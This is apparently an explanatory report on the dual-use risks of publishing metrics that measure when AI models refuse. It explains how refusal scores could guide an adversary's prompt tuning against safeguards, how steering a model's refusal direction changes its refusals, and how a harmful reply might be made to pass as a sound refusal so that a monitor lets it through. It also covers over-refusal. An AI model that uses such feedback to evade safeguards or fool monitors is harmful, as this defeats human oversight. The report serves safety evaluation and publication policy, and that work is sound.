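# Dual-use risks of publishing metrics that measure when AI models refuse

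## What a refusal metric is and why publishing one could matter

A refusal metric is any procedure that turns a language model's refusals, or signs that it will refuse, into a number. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, and a refusal is a reply that declines the request in the prompt. The simplest refusal metric is the refusal rate, the share of prompts in a test set that a model declines to answer. More recent metrics score how well a model picks the questions it should decline, or how closely its internal activity matches the refusal it has just written. Evaluators need these metrics to compare models and to notice when a safeguard has stopped working. The same metrics might also help someone who wants to disable a safeguard, as several researchers who design them acknowledge in their papers.

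Refusals can be hard to count because models sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway, or agree to help and then don't. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and judged each reply by whether it delivered what the user had asked for. By that standard, the models did not comply with 77% of the 3,200 requests, complied fully with 17% and complied partially with 4%. In the other 2%, a safety filter blocked the request and the model wrote nothing.

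When a company runs a model as a service, refusals can come from filters as well as from the model. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, lists three ways a request can be refused: the model declines in ordinary text, a separate classifier cuts the reply off partway, or a validation check rejects the input with an error code. A metric based only on the model's text will miss some of these refusals. Counting all of them measures the whole service, which may be what a customer cares about but is less informative about the model.

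### Safety refusals, knowledge-aware refusals and over-refusals

In a safety refusal, a model declines a request because answering could cause harm, such as a stranger's request for help finding a real person's private phone number. In a knowledge-aware refusal, a model declines a factual question because it does not know the answer. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample question about who was mayor of Kathmandu from 1971 to 1976. If a model does not reliably know the name, it is better for it to say so than to guess.

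Over-refusal means declining a request that the model should have answered. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tests for it with questions that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights. Qwen2-VL, a small model that handles images as well as text, refused 40% of the 25 questions of this type, while DeepSeek-R1 refused none. Pan and colleagues also use the term for factual questions that a model declines but would have answered correctly.

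If safety refusals and knowledge-aware refusals have a common source inside the model, a tool for measuring one might also work on the other. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of matched prompts. A set might include a request for an invented person's phone number, a request for a real person's phone number, and two near-identical prompts that are harmless and answerable. For each kind of refusal, they averaged the difference in the model's internal state between the refused prompts and their answerable counterparts. They then compared the two averages on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The similarity was high, peaking at between 0.70 and 0.79 across six models.

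Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, report what seems to be the opposite result. They found an internal signal that separates answerable mathematics and coding questions from impossible ones, such as dividing by zero, and compared it with the direction behind safety refusals. Across 11 models, the similarity between the two averaged 0.087 when measured in a part of the internal state chosen to bring out the impossibility signal. Over the whole internal state, which is closer to what Son and colleagues measured, the similarity averaged 0.24, with a maximum of 0.78.

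The two studies probably conflict less than they appear to from their numbers. Son and colleagues kept only prompts that all six models refused, so they compared one kind of refusal with another. Du and Hu tested whether a model detects that a question is impossible, and their models almost never refused outright after detecting this. Both results could hold if models seldom act on that detection but produce refusals in much the same way when they do refuse. Neither result establishes that a metric for one kind of refusal works for the other, and Pan and colleagues caution that theirs may not apply to safety refusals.

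### What researchers release along with a metric

Researchers who publish a metric usually publish other materials with it. Pan and colleagues, for example, created the Refusal Index, which measures how closely a model's tendency to refuse follows its tendency to be wrong. Along with the formula, they published a short program that computes the index, the instructions they gave to the tested models and to the judge model that graded the answers, and the evaluation source code. Other teams also release their test prompts, the replies they collected or the score for every prompt. These materials differ a good deal in how they could help someone with bad intentions.

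| Part | What it holds | What a person could take from it to manipulate refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | The definition of the score | Very little without replies to feed into it |
| Evaluation code | Software that sends prompts, collects replies and scores them | Saved labour, mainly in running many trials |
| Judge instructions | The rules by which a judge model labels replies | A ready-made way to sort large numbers of replies |
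| Prompt set | The test requests, sometimes with notes on each | Knowledge of what the tests cover and, with notes, of what sets off a refusal |
| Model replies | The text that each model produced | Examples of requests that succeeded, possibly with harmful content |
| Scores | Totals for a test set, or a value for each prompt | From per-prompt scores, a guide to where refusals are weak |

The formula seems the least worrying of these. The Refusal Index is a form of rank correlation, a standard statistic, and a competent programmer could rebuild it from a one-sentence description. Prompt sets deserve more thought. Yuan and colleagues mark the words in each test prompt that are likely to cause a refusal, which helps developers fix over-refusal but could also help someone provoke it. Releasing the models' replies carries a separate risk. Models at least partly complied with something harmful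 in about a fifth of the requests that Li and colleagues sent, so a team that releases every reply may be releasing harmful text, regardless of the metric.

The level of detail in published scores also matters. The *BioRefusalAudit Interactive Explorer* (2026) is a public web page where visitors can sort and filter the results for 75 biology prompts, tested on a small open model called Gemma 2. The model never flatly refused, so the total is uninformative, but the results for individual prompts reveal more. When the model had room for 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 80, 14 of the 75 prompts drew a different type of response. Anyone who knows which 14, whether a developer planning repairs or someone else, knows where the model's behaviour is unstable.

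### Dual use and the two directions of misuse

Knowledge or a tool is dual-use when the same features make it both beneficial and useful for causing harm. The usual examples come from biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* cites tools for creating new treatments, which people can also use to study dangerous toxins. Refusal metrics fit the definition because developers and attackers can both use a score to learn whether a safeguard held.

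Misuse can mean suppressing refusals or inducing them. Suppressing refusals, or making a model answer requests it would have declined, gets most of the attention because the answers may help someone do serious damage. Inducing refusals, or making a model decline requests it would have answered, harms its ordinary users. SecureBio warns that a model that declines whenever in doubt could affect clinicians, frustrate students and teachers, and delay legitimate research. Someone who deliberately made a model behave this way would cause the same harms. Both problems are milder for factual questions, where suppressing a model's knowledge-aware refusals leads it to give confident wrong answers, and inducing refusals leads it to decline questions it could have answered correctly.

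Attempts to reduce over-refusal can also make models more compliant with unsafe prompts. Yuan and colleagues tried three methods on four Llama models, and all three raised compliance with both safe and unsafe prompts. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, one method raised compliance with safe prompts from 86.8% to 96.4% and with unsafe prompts from 28.5% to 44.0%. Another raised safe compliance slightly more, to 97.5%, but unsafe compliance only to 32.0%, so the size of the trade-off depends on the method. Yuan and colleagues concede that their methods "could be misused to bypass safety checks". Their evidence concerns techniques that change refusals, however, whereas a metric only measures them. Someone using such a technique could use a metric to check whether it worked, and how useful that is depends on what else they have.

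### Querying a model and holding its weights

How much publishing a refusal metric matters depends largely on what access people have to the model. If they can only send prompts to a company's servers and read the responses, the company can filter the traffic, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Someone who has the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training that determine its behaviour, can run the model unmonitored on private hardware, inspect its internal state and alter it.

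Hosted models are still vulnerable to attack. In late 2025, the International AI Safety Report (2025) estimated that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time when they had ten attempts, even though developers were combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring. The same report estimated that open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by less than a year. Misuse of open-weight models is also harder to prevent and trace, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the report's 2026 edition.

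Anyone who can query a model can compute its Refusal Index, because the metric needs only the model's replies. But it gives one figure for a whole test set, and Pan and colleagues say that a stable figure takes a larger set than ordinary accuracy scores do. The index is therefore a poor guide to whether any particular wording worked. BioRefusalAudit, a tool for testing how models respond to biology requests, gives each prompt a divergence score, which compares what the model wrote with what was going on inside it. Only someone who has the model's weights can compute that score.

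Both groups also have alternatives. People who query Claude receive a label naming the policy category whenever a classifier stops a reply, so they already get some feedback on each prompt. People with the weights can intervene on the model directly. Son and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests more often by adding a refusal direction to the models' internal state, and they cite earlier work that changed safety refusals by removing such a direction. A publication should therefore be judged by its counterfactual gain, which is what it lets someone do beyond what they could do without it.

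### What the authors of two metrics warn about

Two papers raise the concern directly. Pan and colleagues write in their ethics statement that the Refusal Index "could theoretically inform strategies to manipulate model refusal behavior", which covers both suppressing and inducing refusals. They do not explain how the manipulation would work, and "theoretically" suggests that they did not consider it likely. They stress that they intend the index for safety evaluation and model development, and they published the code despite the concern.

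DeLeeuw (2026) is more specific in *BioRefusalAudit*. DeLeeuw, an independent researcher, built the tool over a hackathon weekend, released it under a restrictive licence and restricted access to part of the prompt set. An appendix on dual use warns that an adversary could use the divergence scores as "prompt optimization feedback", repeatedly rewording a request and using the scores to see which versions were getting closer to the goal. This requires per-prompt detail, which the Refusal Index lacks.

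The rest of DeLeeuw's sentence is puzzling. It describes the adversary as looking for phrasings "that produce low D under surface refusals", where D is the divergence score. But on the paper's own scale, a low score indicates a sound refusal, in which the model's internal activity matches its words. A person looking for weak refusals would presumably want high scores. Elsewhere, DeLeeuw describes the danger as a search for phrasings that "evade refusal circuits", which makes more sense. The score may also give an adversary poor feedback, because when DeLeeuw calibrated it on separate, differently worded prompts, the ordering of harmless and hazardous requests came out reversed.

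Li et al. and Son et al. give similar but general warnings about their own work. None of these teams reports trying to misuse its own metric, so the warnings are informed opinion about what might happen. The warnings deserve attention because the people who built the tools know them best, but they don't indicate how large the risk is.

Three questions remain for anyone deciding what to do with a refusal metric. How much would publishing it help someone suppress or induce refusals, beyond what they can already do? How much would it help people who evaluate models for safety? Given those answers, which parts of the bundle should researchers release, and to whom?

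## How refusal metrics are computed and what each one reveals

A researcher can look for refusals in the text of a model's reply, in the probabilities the model assigns just before it starts to write, or in its internal activity while it writes. The five metrics below cover all three. They need different kinds of access to the model and make different kinds of error, and one of them can only score a whole test set. These differences matter for misuse because someone who wants to change how a model responds to a particular prompt needs a score for that prompt that changes when the refusal does.

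### Matching stock phrases

Many refusals contain the same few phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", so the easiest way to count refusals is to search for those phrases. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses a list of twelve. A reply scores 1 if it contains any of them, ignoring capitalization, and 0 otherwise. The refusal rate is the average score over a prompt set. The method needs only the text of the replies, so it works on any model a person can query.

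Lists of refusal phrases miss refusals that are worded differently. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a list of 31 phrases on 200 replies from 32 models, after two people had labelled each reply and settled their disagreements. Of the 57 replies the list flagged, 93% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 real refusals, mostly indirect ones. Counting only flagged replies would put the refusal rate at 28.5%, when the true rate was 47%.

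*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) describes indirect refusals such as citing a policy, asking for missing context, and softer kinds of deflection. A phrase list can miss these, so a developer who trained a model to decline in gentler language could see its measured refusal rate fall even though the model declined just as often. Phrase lists also make comparisons between models less reliable, because a list will match some models' wording better than others'.

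Stock phrases can also appear in replies that go on to help. Arditi and colleagues show a reply that opens by declining and then provides harmful content, which their phrase list counts as a refusal. In another example, a user asks for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, and the model explains that the Earth is round. The list counts that as a non-refusal, although the model never supplied what the user wanted. For such cases, they add a second score from a classifier that checks whether the reply is harmful. Anyone who tuned prompts against the phrase list alone could likewise get rid of the phrases and still get a refusal.

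### Labelling by a judge model

A judge model reads a request and the reply to it, and returns a label such as "refused", "partial" or "complied". The judge can be a general-purpose model that follows written instructions or a smaller model trained on human labels. Quan and colleagues tried one of each on their 200 replies, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the general-purpose judge and a smaller judge from SORRY-Bench, a published benchmark of refusals. The error counts below are calculated from the accuracy figures they report.

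| Method | Agreement with human labels | Refusals missed (of 94) | Other replies labelled as refusals (of 106) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 77.5% | 41 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 10 | 2 |
| SORRY-Bench judge | 90.0% | 7 | 13 |

Both judges did about as well as could be expected, since the two people agreed on only 90.5% of the replies before discussing them. Other teams report similar figures. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, the judge matched the agreed human labels on 95 of 100 replies.

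Judges err in different directions. GPT-4o missed more refusals than it falsely flagged, while the SORRY-Bench judge did the opposite. Two further checks also found judges that mostly erred by labelling non-refusals as refusals. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a panel of three judges matched the majority view of three people on 45 of 50 replies, and all five errors were non-refusals that the panel called refusals. The people had split two to one on each of those five, so these may be ambiguous replies more than plain mistakes. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a pair of judges matched a human reader on 81 of 89 replies, and seven of the eight errors were non-refusals called refusals. The researchers had deliberately picked replies that were hard to label, which makes this figure pessimistic. But they left out 11 replies on which the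 two judges disagreed, and a single author supplied all the human labels.

Errors of this size matter less for a refusal rate than for a single prompt. The SORRY-Bench judge got 20 of the 200 labels wrong, but its errors partly cancelled out, so it counted 100 refusals when there were 94. Someone relying on the label for one prompt would be misled about one time in ten, although they could reduce this risk by repeating the test.

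Bugs in the surrounding software can distort refusal counts more than the judge does. In the first run of BioRefusalAudit, a bug made the program fall back on a default when judging failed, which mislabelled 29 of 75 replies as refusals. DeLeeuw found the error and relabelled the stored replies by matching text patterns, which left no refusals. A reader who saw only the original total would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model, and could not have found the mistake without the replies.

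A reply correctly labeled as compliant may not be dangerous. Quan and colleagues asked models to design toxin-like proteins and ran the results through software that estimates whether a sequence is plausible and toxic. Across the 32 models, the refusal rate had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the share of replies that passed this screen, partly because some models often complied but wrote nonsense.

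A judge needs no special access to the model under test, but it requires one complete reply and one judgement per prompt. Quan and colleagues needed about 20,000 labels and chose the SORRY-Bench judge because it ran on their own hardware, whereas each call to GPT-4o cost money. A judge also gives the same label, "refused", to a model that came close to answering and a model that was never going to answer, so someone rewording a prompt would see no sign of progress until the reply changed category.

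### The log-odds of a refusal opening

Models write one token at a time, and before each one they assign a probability to every token in their vocabulary. Arditi and colleagues use this to estimate whether a model will refuse without having it write anything. They list the tokens that usually open a given model's refusals, then add up the probabilities that the model assigns to those tokens as the start of its reply. If the sum is P, the metric is its log-odds:

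log-odds = log(P ÷ (1 − P))

A P of 50% gives a score of 0. A P of 90% gives about 2.2 and 99% gives about 4.6, while 10% and 1% give about -2.2 and -4.6. The logarithm spreads out the extremes. Going from 99% to 99.9% changes P by less than one percentage point but raises the score from 4.6 to 6.9, so the metric separates a likely refusal from a nearly certain one.

The calculation requires the model's next-token probabilities. Anyone with the weights can read these directly, but users of a hosted model can see them only if the company supplies them. The method is fast because the model processes the prompt once and stops. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes it as an efficient proxy for the chance of a refusal, but notes that someone must compile the list of opening tokens by hand.

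The list is also a source of error. For some model families, Arditi and colleagues list only the token for "I", because those models' refusals usually begin with it, but many helpful replies could too. The metric also uses only the first token, so it can't detect when a model apologises and then answers, or starts agreeably and declines in its second sentence. It would need some adjustment for models that write out their reasoning before they reply, since their first token belongs to the reasoning.

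Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, measured the errors of a closely related metric, the log-probability that a small Llama model begins its reply with "I can't". About 88% of the model's refusals began that way, and the score missed subtler ones. The score distinguished refused prompts from answered ones with an AUROC of 0.764, meaning that a randomly chosen refused prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen answered one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

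The score's values are hard to interpret. Habibi and colleagues built a simplified model of their score and looked for the cutoff that best separated refusals from answers. The cutoffs were between about −26 and −28, which correspond to probabilities far below one in a billion. Probabilities that low are hard to reconcile with an opening that accounts for most of the model's refusals. At best, the score ranks prompts by how likely the model is to refuse them, but it doesn't give the actual chance of a refusal.

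*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes another problem, which arises from using whole phrases instead of single tokens. Each additional token multiplies the phrase's probability by a number below one, so a long apology scores lower than a short one even if the model is equally inclined to refuse. This distorts comparisons between languages and between models that divide words into tokens differently. The remedy is to divide each stock phrase's log-probability by its number of tokens, then select the phrase with the highest score.

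The log-odds score has errors, but unlike a judge label, it can change while the reply stays the same. Suppose two versions of a prompt both lead to a refusal, but P is 99.9% for one and 60% for the other. A judge would label both replies "refused", while the log-odds would be about 6.9 and 0.4. Evaluators can use the lower score as early notice that a safeguard is close to failing. Someone with bad intentions could also use the scores to see which version was closer to getting an answer, provided that the scores were accurate for that model.

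### The Refusal Index

The Refusal Index measures whether a model declines the factual questions it is likely to get wrong. Pan and colleagues define it as Spearman's rank correlation between the probability that the model declines a question and the probability that it gets the question wrong. This correlation compares the order of the questions when sorted by each probability. An index of 1 means the two orders are identical, so the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong. An index of 0 means its refusals are unrelated to its mistakes, and a negative index means it tends to decline questions it could have answered.

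A single run of a test doesn't show either probability. It shows only whether the model declined each question and whether the answers it gave were right, not whether it would have been right about the questions it declined. Pan and colleagues test this with a second pass. In the first pass, the model may answer or decline. In the second, it receives only the questions it declined and is told it must answer, and the researchers count any further refusal as a wrong answer. They then know, for every question, whether the model declined it when it had the choice and whether its answer was wrong when it gave one.

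Getting from these yes-or-no facts to a correlation takes an assumption. Pan and colleagues suppose that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's tendency to decline it and one for its tendency to get it wrong. Both scores follow a bell curve. The model declines when the first score is above some threshold and errs when the second is above another. The overall refusal rate and error rate determine the two thresholds, which leaves only the correlation between the hidden scores, ρ. The researchers choose the value of ρ that makes the observed counts most likely, a standard statistic known as the tetrachoric correlation. Finally, they convert it to a rank correlation:

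Refusal Index = (6 ÷ π) × arcsin(ρ ÷ 2)

#### A worked example

Suppose a model declines 50 of 100 questions. When it has to answer all 100, it gets 50 wrong, including 40 of the questions it declined.

| | Wrong when it must answer | Right when it must answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Answered | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Because both rates are 50%, the thresholds are in the middle of their bell curves, and the share of questions in both groups is ¼ + arcsin(ρ) ÷ 2π. Setting this equal to 0.40 gives arcsin(ρ) = 0.3π, or 54 degrees, so ρ is about 0.81. The conversion formula then gives an index of about 0.80.

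Now suppose that only 25 questions are in both groups, as would happen if the model tossed a coin to decide whether to decline. The formula gives a ρ of 0, so the index is also 0. The refusal rate is 50% in both cases, so only the index distinguishes the two models.

The index can also stay the same while the refusal rate changes a great deal. If the first model declines only 20 questions, 19 of which it would have got wrong, its index is about 0.79. If it declines 80 questions, including 49 of the 50 it would have got wrong, its index is again about 0.79.

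#### The stability test

Pan and colleagues wanted this behaviour because a developer can easily make a model more cautious without making it better at recognising what it doesn't know. They tested for it with five models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran the first pass four times per model, each time with a system prompt (instructions placed before the question) that encouraged a different level of caution. For each metric, they took the difference between its values in the runs with the most and fewest refusals, and divided it by the metric's average across runs.

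Averaged over the five models, the refusal rate changed by 0.98 on this scale, so the gap between the boldest and most cautious runs was about as large as the typical refusal rate. The index changed by an average of only 0.07, but this understates how much it varied because positive and negative changes partly cancel out. The individual values ranged from −0.19 to +0.42, and their average size was 0.18 ignoring signs. The coefficient of variation, which measures spread relative to the average and doesn't have this problem, was 0.39 for the refusal rate and 0.09 for the index. The index is therefore about four or five times as stable as the refusal rate, rather than the fourteen times implied by comparing 0.98 with 0.07.

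Much of the change came from one model, Gemma-3-12B, which had the largest shifts in both refusal rate (2.04) and index (0.42). Another reason to doubt its results is that the index Pan and colleagues report for it, 0.25, lies outside its own 95% confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.19.

A measure that barely changes when the refusal rate does is of little help to someone trying to change that rate. If someone reworded a system prompt and the model went from declining 80 questions to declining 20, the index might not change at all. The refusal rate from the first pass would already show the drop, without a second pass or any statistics. The index could be more useful to someone who wanted a model to decline questions regardless of what it knows, since success would push the score towards zero. Even then, the score would describe only the set of questions as a whole.

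#### How accurate the index is

The best evidence that the index measures what it should is its agreement with a slower method. Pan and colleagues asked a model each question 100 times and used the share of refusals as a direct estimate of the chance that it would refuse. They then used AUROC to measure how well this estimate separated right answers from wrong ones. Across models, the index had a correlation of 85% with this AUROC score, higher than any other metric they tried, and it needed at most two replies per question instead of 100.

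Their check on the bell-curve assumption is less convincing. They compared the bell curve with three alternative shapes and found that it fitted best on average, although it beat one of them, the Gumbel copula, in only about 62% of cases. But once the refusal rate and error rate are fixed, only one number in a two-by-two table can still vary. Any one-parameter shape that allows enough correlation can match that number exactly, so such a table gives very little evidence about which shape is right.

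The index also has practical sources of error. The software detects refusals by looking for an exact marker that the model is told to use, and a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, grades everything else. The index needs about 25% more questions to be as stable as simpler accuracy measures. People who reuse the published code could also enter the wrong value, because the accompanying text describes one input as accuracy on the questions that the model attempted, but the code expects correct answers as a share of all questions. In the worked example, the right input is 0.40. Entering 0.80, as the description suggests, would return an index of almost exactly 1.

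### BioRefusalAudit's divergence score

The divergence score, D, is for judging whether a refusal is more than words. When a model refuses a hazardous biology request, DeLeeuw expects internal activity related to refusal to be high and activity related to the hazard to be low. If the hazard-related activity continues, the refusal may be shallow, and a small change to the prompt might undo it. The formula is:

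D = 1 − cos(f, Tᵀs)

Here s is a list of five numbers that show how strongly the judges consider the reply a refusal, an answer, a partial answer, a hedge or an evasion. The five numbers in f describe the model's internal activity related to biology content, hazard vocabulary, refusal, hedging and signs of deception. Because the two lists measure different things, a grid of numbers called T converts s into the internal activity we would expect to accompany the reply. The cosine measures how closely the expected and actual patterns point in the same direction. D is 0 if they match perfectly, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are opposites.

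To compute f, the software records the model's internal state about halfway through its layers while the model writes. A sparse autoencoder then splits this state into thousands of separate features, and the software sorts a selection of them into the five categories. The calculation requires the model's weights, a sparse autoencoder trained for that model, a catalogue of features, a suitable T and a judge.

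In DeLeeuw's table for interpreting the results, a refusal with a low D is deep, or structurally sound, because the refusal features are active and the hazard features are not. A refusal with a high D is shallow. When the model answers with a high D, refusal features were active but did not prevent the answer.

#### The gap on one small model

Gemma 4 E2B-IT, a small open model, complied in 59 of 75 replies and refused in the other 16. D averaged 0.896 for the compliant replies and 0.249 for the refusals, and the two groups' scores didn't overlap. DeLeeuw calls this the cleanest sign that D can separate different kinds of response, but cautions that the result comes from one model and needs replication.

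The numbers may not show even that much. D had a standard deviation of only 0.001 across the 59 replies that complied and 0.004 across the 16 refusals. The prompts ranged from classroom biology to requests close to real hazards, so one would expect a measure of internal activity to vary more than this. The most likely explanation is that f was nearly the same for every prompt and that D changed only because the judges' label did. If so, D only indicated whether the model refused. DeLeeuw provides some support for this reading. The autoencoder was supposed to learn to separate hazardous from harmless biology, but that part of its training failed because there were too few hazard examples, and the paper acknowledges that nobody has validated the tool as a hazard detector.

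#### The reversed ordering

The results for an older model, Gemma 2 2B-IT, have a different weakness in that they depend on the prompts used to fit T. When DeLeeuw fitted T to the same 75 prompts being scored, D was higher on average for prompts close to a hazard than for harmless ones, with an effect size of 1.29 (the difference between the averages, in standard deviations). When T came from a separate set of prompts with different framing, the effect size was −0.967, so harmless prompts had the higher average. Because the direction of the difference depends on how D is calibrated, D can't yet support conclusions about new prompts, and DeLeeuw describes these values as a demonstration, not as validated metrics. Scores that use different versions of T also can't be compared with each other.

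The feature categories are also uncertain. DeLeeuw selected features statistically, and many of the leading ones responded to general technical and governance vocabulary. In a follow-up with 100 harmless biology prompts, features that supposedly indicate refusal were active in 82 cases where the model answered, so they may simply respond to biology.

#### Which scores an adversary would want

These problems bear on the paper's puzzling warning about misuse. It describes an adversary looking for refusals with low scores, but DeLeeuw's own table treats those refusals as the soundest. The warning would make more sense if the adversary were targeting the audit instead of the model. An adversary might want a reply that conveys something useful but looks like a refusal and scores as a deep one, so that an automated monitor would let it pass. This isn't in the paper, however, and the simplest explanation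 is that "low" should have been "high".

D would currently be an unreliable guide, whichever direction was intended. On Gemma 4 it seems to add almost nothing to the judge's label, and on Gemma 2 an adversary wouldn't know in advance whether higher or lower scores were better. A larger catalogue of validated features might make D more reliable, and therefore more useful to both evaluators and adversaries.

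### Properties that would help someone tune prompts

A score is most useful for tuning a prompt if it applies to that prompt alone, is available through ordinary queries, shows small changes and reliably follows the model's behaviour. Low compute use also helps, because tuning may take many attempts. None of the five metrics has all of these properties. For a hosted model, judge labels come closest, since they are accurate and need only the replies, but they show no progress until the category changes. The log-odds score shows partial progress and takes even less compute, but it is less reliable and mainly available to people who hold the weights. The Refusal Index is the least suitable, because it has no value for a single prompt and is designed to stay stable when the refusal rate changes.

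| Metric | Scores a single prompt? | Works without the weights? | Shows small changes? | Works without a written reply? | Follows changes in refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrases | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly; missed 41 of 94 refusals in one test |
| Judge model | Yes | Yes | No, apart from a "partial" label | No | Yes; 90–95% agreement with people in most tests |
| Log-odds of a refusal opening | Yes | Only if the service supplies probabilities | Yes | Yes | Partly; a close relative ranked prompts correctly 76% of the time |
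| Refusal Index | No | Yes | Only across a large set | No; needs two passes | Barely, by design |
| Divergence score D | Yes | No | In principle | No | Uncertain; the ordering reversed under a separate calibration |

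## The case for publishing metrics and code in full

Most refusal metrics need only the text of a model's replies, which anyone who uses the model can read. Someone trying to get past a safeguard can therefore already see whether an attempt worked. People who favour full publication argue that withholding a refusal metric keeps very little from that person but stops outsiders from checking a company's claims about its own safeguards.

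Secrecy may not last, either. Schneier on Security's *The Non-Security of Secrecy* warns that secrets are fragile, and that a system that depends on one for its security can't become secure again after a leak. Cipher keys are tolerable secrets because people can easily replace them after a leak, which they can't do with the formula for a refusal rate.

Someone who helped to popularise the slogan "no security through obscurity" has written a partial dissent, hosted by CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University. They argue that secrecy does provide some security because it increases the work an attacker has to do. Published evaluation code saves attackers some of this work, mainly in sorting large numbers of replies. But a general-purpose judge model with a paragraph of instructions can sort them too, and current models can write the surrounding software on request, so withholding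 the code would not delay anyone for long.

### Results that others can rerun

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) argues that many studies of jailbreaks, the prompts that get past a model's safeguards, were impossible to reproduce because researchers kept their prompts private, used closed code, or tested hosted models that later changed. Chao and colleagues responded by publishing nearly all their materials: 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless ones on the same topics, jailbreak prompts, replies, scoring code and a judge model. They chose Llama-3-70B as the judge over GPT-4 because the two were about equally accurate, but GPT-4 was expensive to query and its owner could change it.

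They gave three reasons for thinking the release was safe: attackers already had the code for most jailbreaks, search engines already offered most of the harmful information, and developers could train models on the published prompts to make them more resistant. The first reason applies even more strongly to a metric, since counting refusals is easier than defeating them. The second was about the models of 2024, and it weakens as models become able to give expert help that a search wouldn't find. The third is a benefit of releasing jailbreak prompts, so it does little to justify releasing a metric.

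Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 272 studies of prompt security and argue that a jailbreak's success rate depends on the whole set-up: the model, the attack, the defence, the sample of prompts and the judge. They took about 400 saved replies to a jailbreak that disguises the original request, and had the same judge model label them twice. The judge labelled between 83% and 94% of the replies harmful when it was given the disguised prompt, depending on which model had helped to write the prompts, but only 3% to 18% when it was given the original request. A reader who had only the final percentage could not know which prompt the judge had been given.

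The choice of metric can also reverse a finding. One defence that Hong and colleagues tested adds specially tuned safety instructions to each prompt. It increased the share of harmful replies by 3.2 percentage points as measured by a judge that read their content, but reduced it by 2.0 points as measured by a check for refusal wording. Hong and colleagues did not compare their judges with human labels, so it is unclear which figure is more accurate. A developer who reported only the second would be advertising a defence that may make models less safe, and outsiders would need the replies and the scoring rules to find out.

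The main reason to want people other than developers to be able to measure refusals is that a company can, even without being dishonest, settle on the phrase list or judge that makes its model look good. Outsiders also catch ordinary mistakes. For example, anyone can discover that the Refusal Index's code takes a different input from the one its documentation describes, because the researchers published both.

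Along with a metric, Hong and colleagues released materials that include 445,752 jailbreak prompts, gathered from public sources, and 166,200 records of how models responded to harmful requests. They acknowledge that these "could also lower the barrier to bypassing safeguards". They judge that reproducible comparisons, better testing of defences and scrutiny of misleading safety measurements justify the release, although these benefits don't remove the risk of misuse. They don't try to estimate the benefits or the risk, but anyone who accepts their judgement about the prompts should readily accept the release of scoring code, which contains no jailbreak prompts.

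### Kerckhoffs's principle

The general argument against relying on secrecy comes from cryptography. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system, meaning its tables, code books and devices, must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The key, a short piece of information that the correspondents agree on and can change, would remain secret.

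Kerckhoffs's reasons were practical. Many officers would have to share a secret code book, and the army could lose it in any engagement, so in effect only the top commanders could use one. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. He also defended exposing the weaknesses of ciphers then in use, since officers who had learned to break ciphers would make fewer mistakes with their own. He told of a coded dispatch that reached the French war ministry on a Sunday when the head of the cipher office was away. The minister asked his son, an officer, to try reading it without the key, and the son succeeded within hours.

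The point about code books also applies to refusal metrics. If a metric has to stay secret, a few companies and their trusted partners can use it, but universities, customers and smaller developers cannot. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity" (2025)*, which applies the lessons of computer security to AI, lists sceptics' fears about too much transparency, including harm to trade secrets, data privacy and public safety. A formula for counting refusals reveals no trade secrets or personal data, so only the safety worry seems relevant.

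Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason not to depend on keeping a metric secret, but it doesn't show that publishing one is harmless when the safeguard itself is weak. His first requirement was that the cipher be unbreakable in practice, and the key made this possible even when the enemy knew the method. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, point out that people who quote the principle often forget the requirement for a replaceable key. A language model's refusals have no such key, because they come from training and a developer can't change them overnight.

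### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Armies have good reason to keep many secrets. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the law professor Peter Swire gives the example of a military base, which would not reveal where its booby traps are. But software developers often have to reveal a good deal about their code before others will trust it. Swire gave a fuller account of this difference in 2004 and announced it to security specialists in *New paper on Security and Obscurity*.

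Swire compares two effects of a disclosure, according to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, a summary of the 2004 article. Disclosure may help attackers by revealing a weakness they would have missed. It may help defenders by teaching them how to fix the weakness or by alerting more of them to it. The two effects give four cases:

| | Little help to attackers | Much help to attackers |
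|---|---|---|
| **Much help to defenders** | Open source | Information sharing |
| **Little help to defenders** | Public domain | Military |

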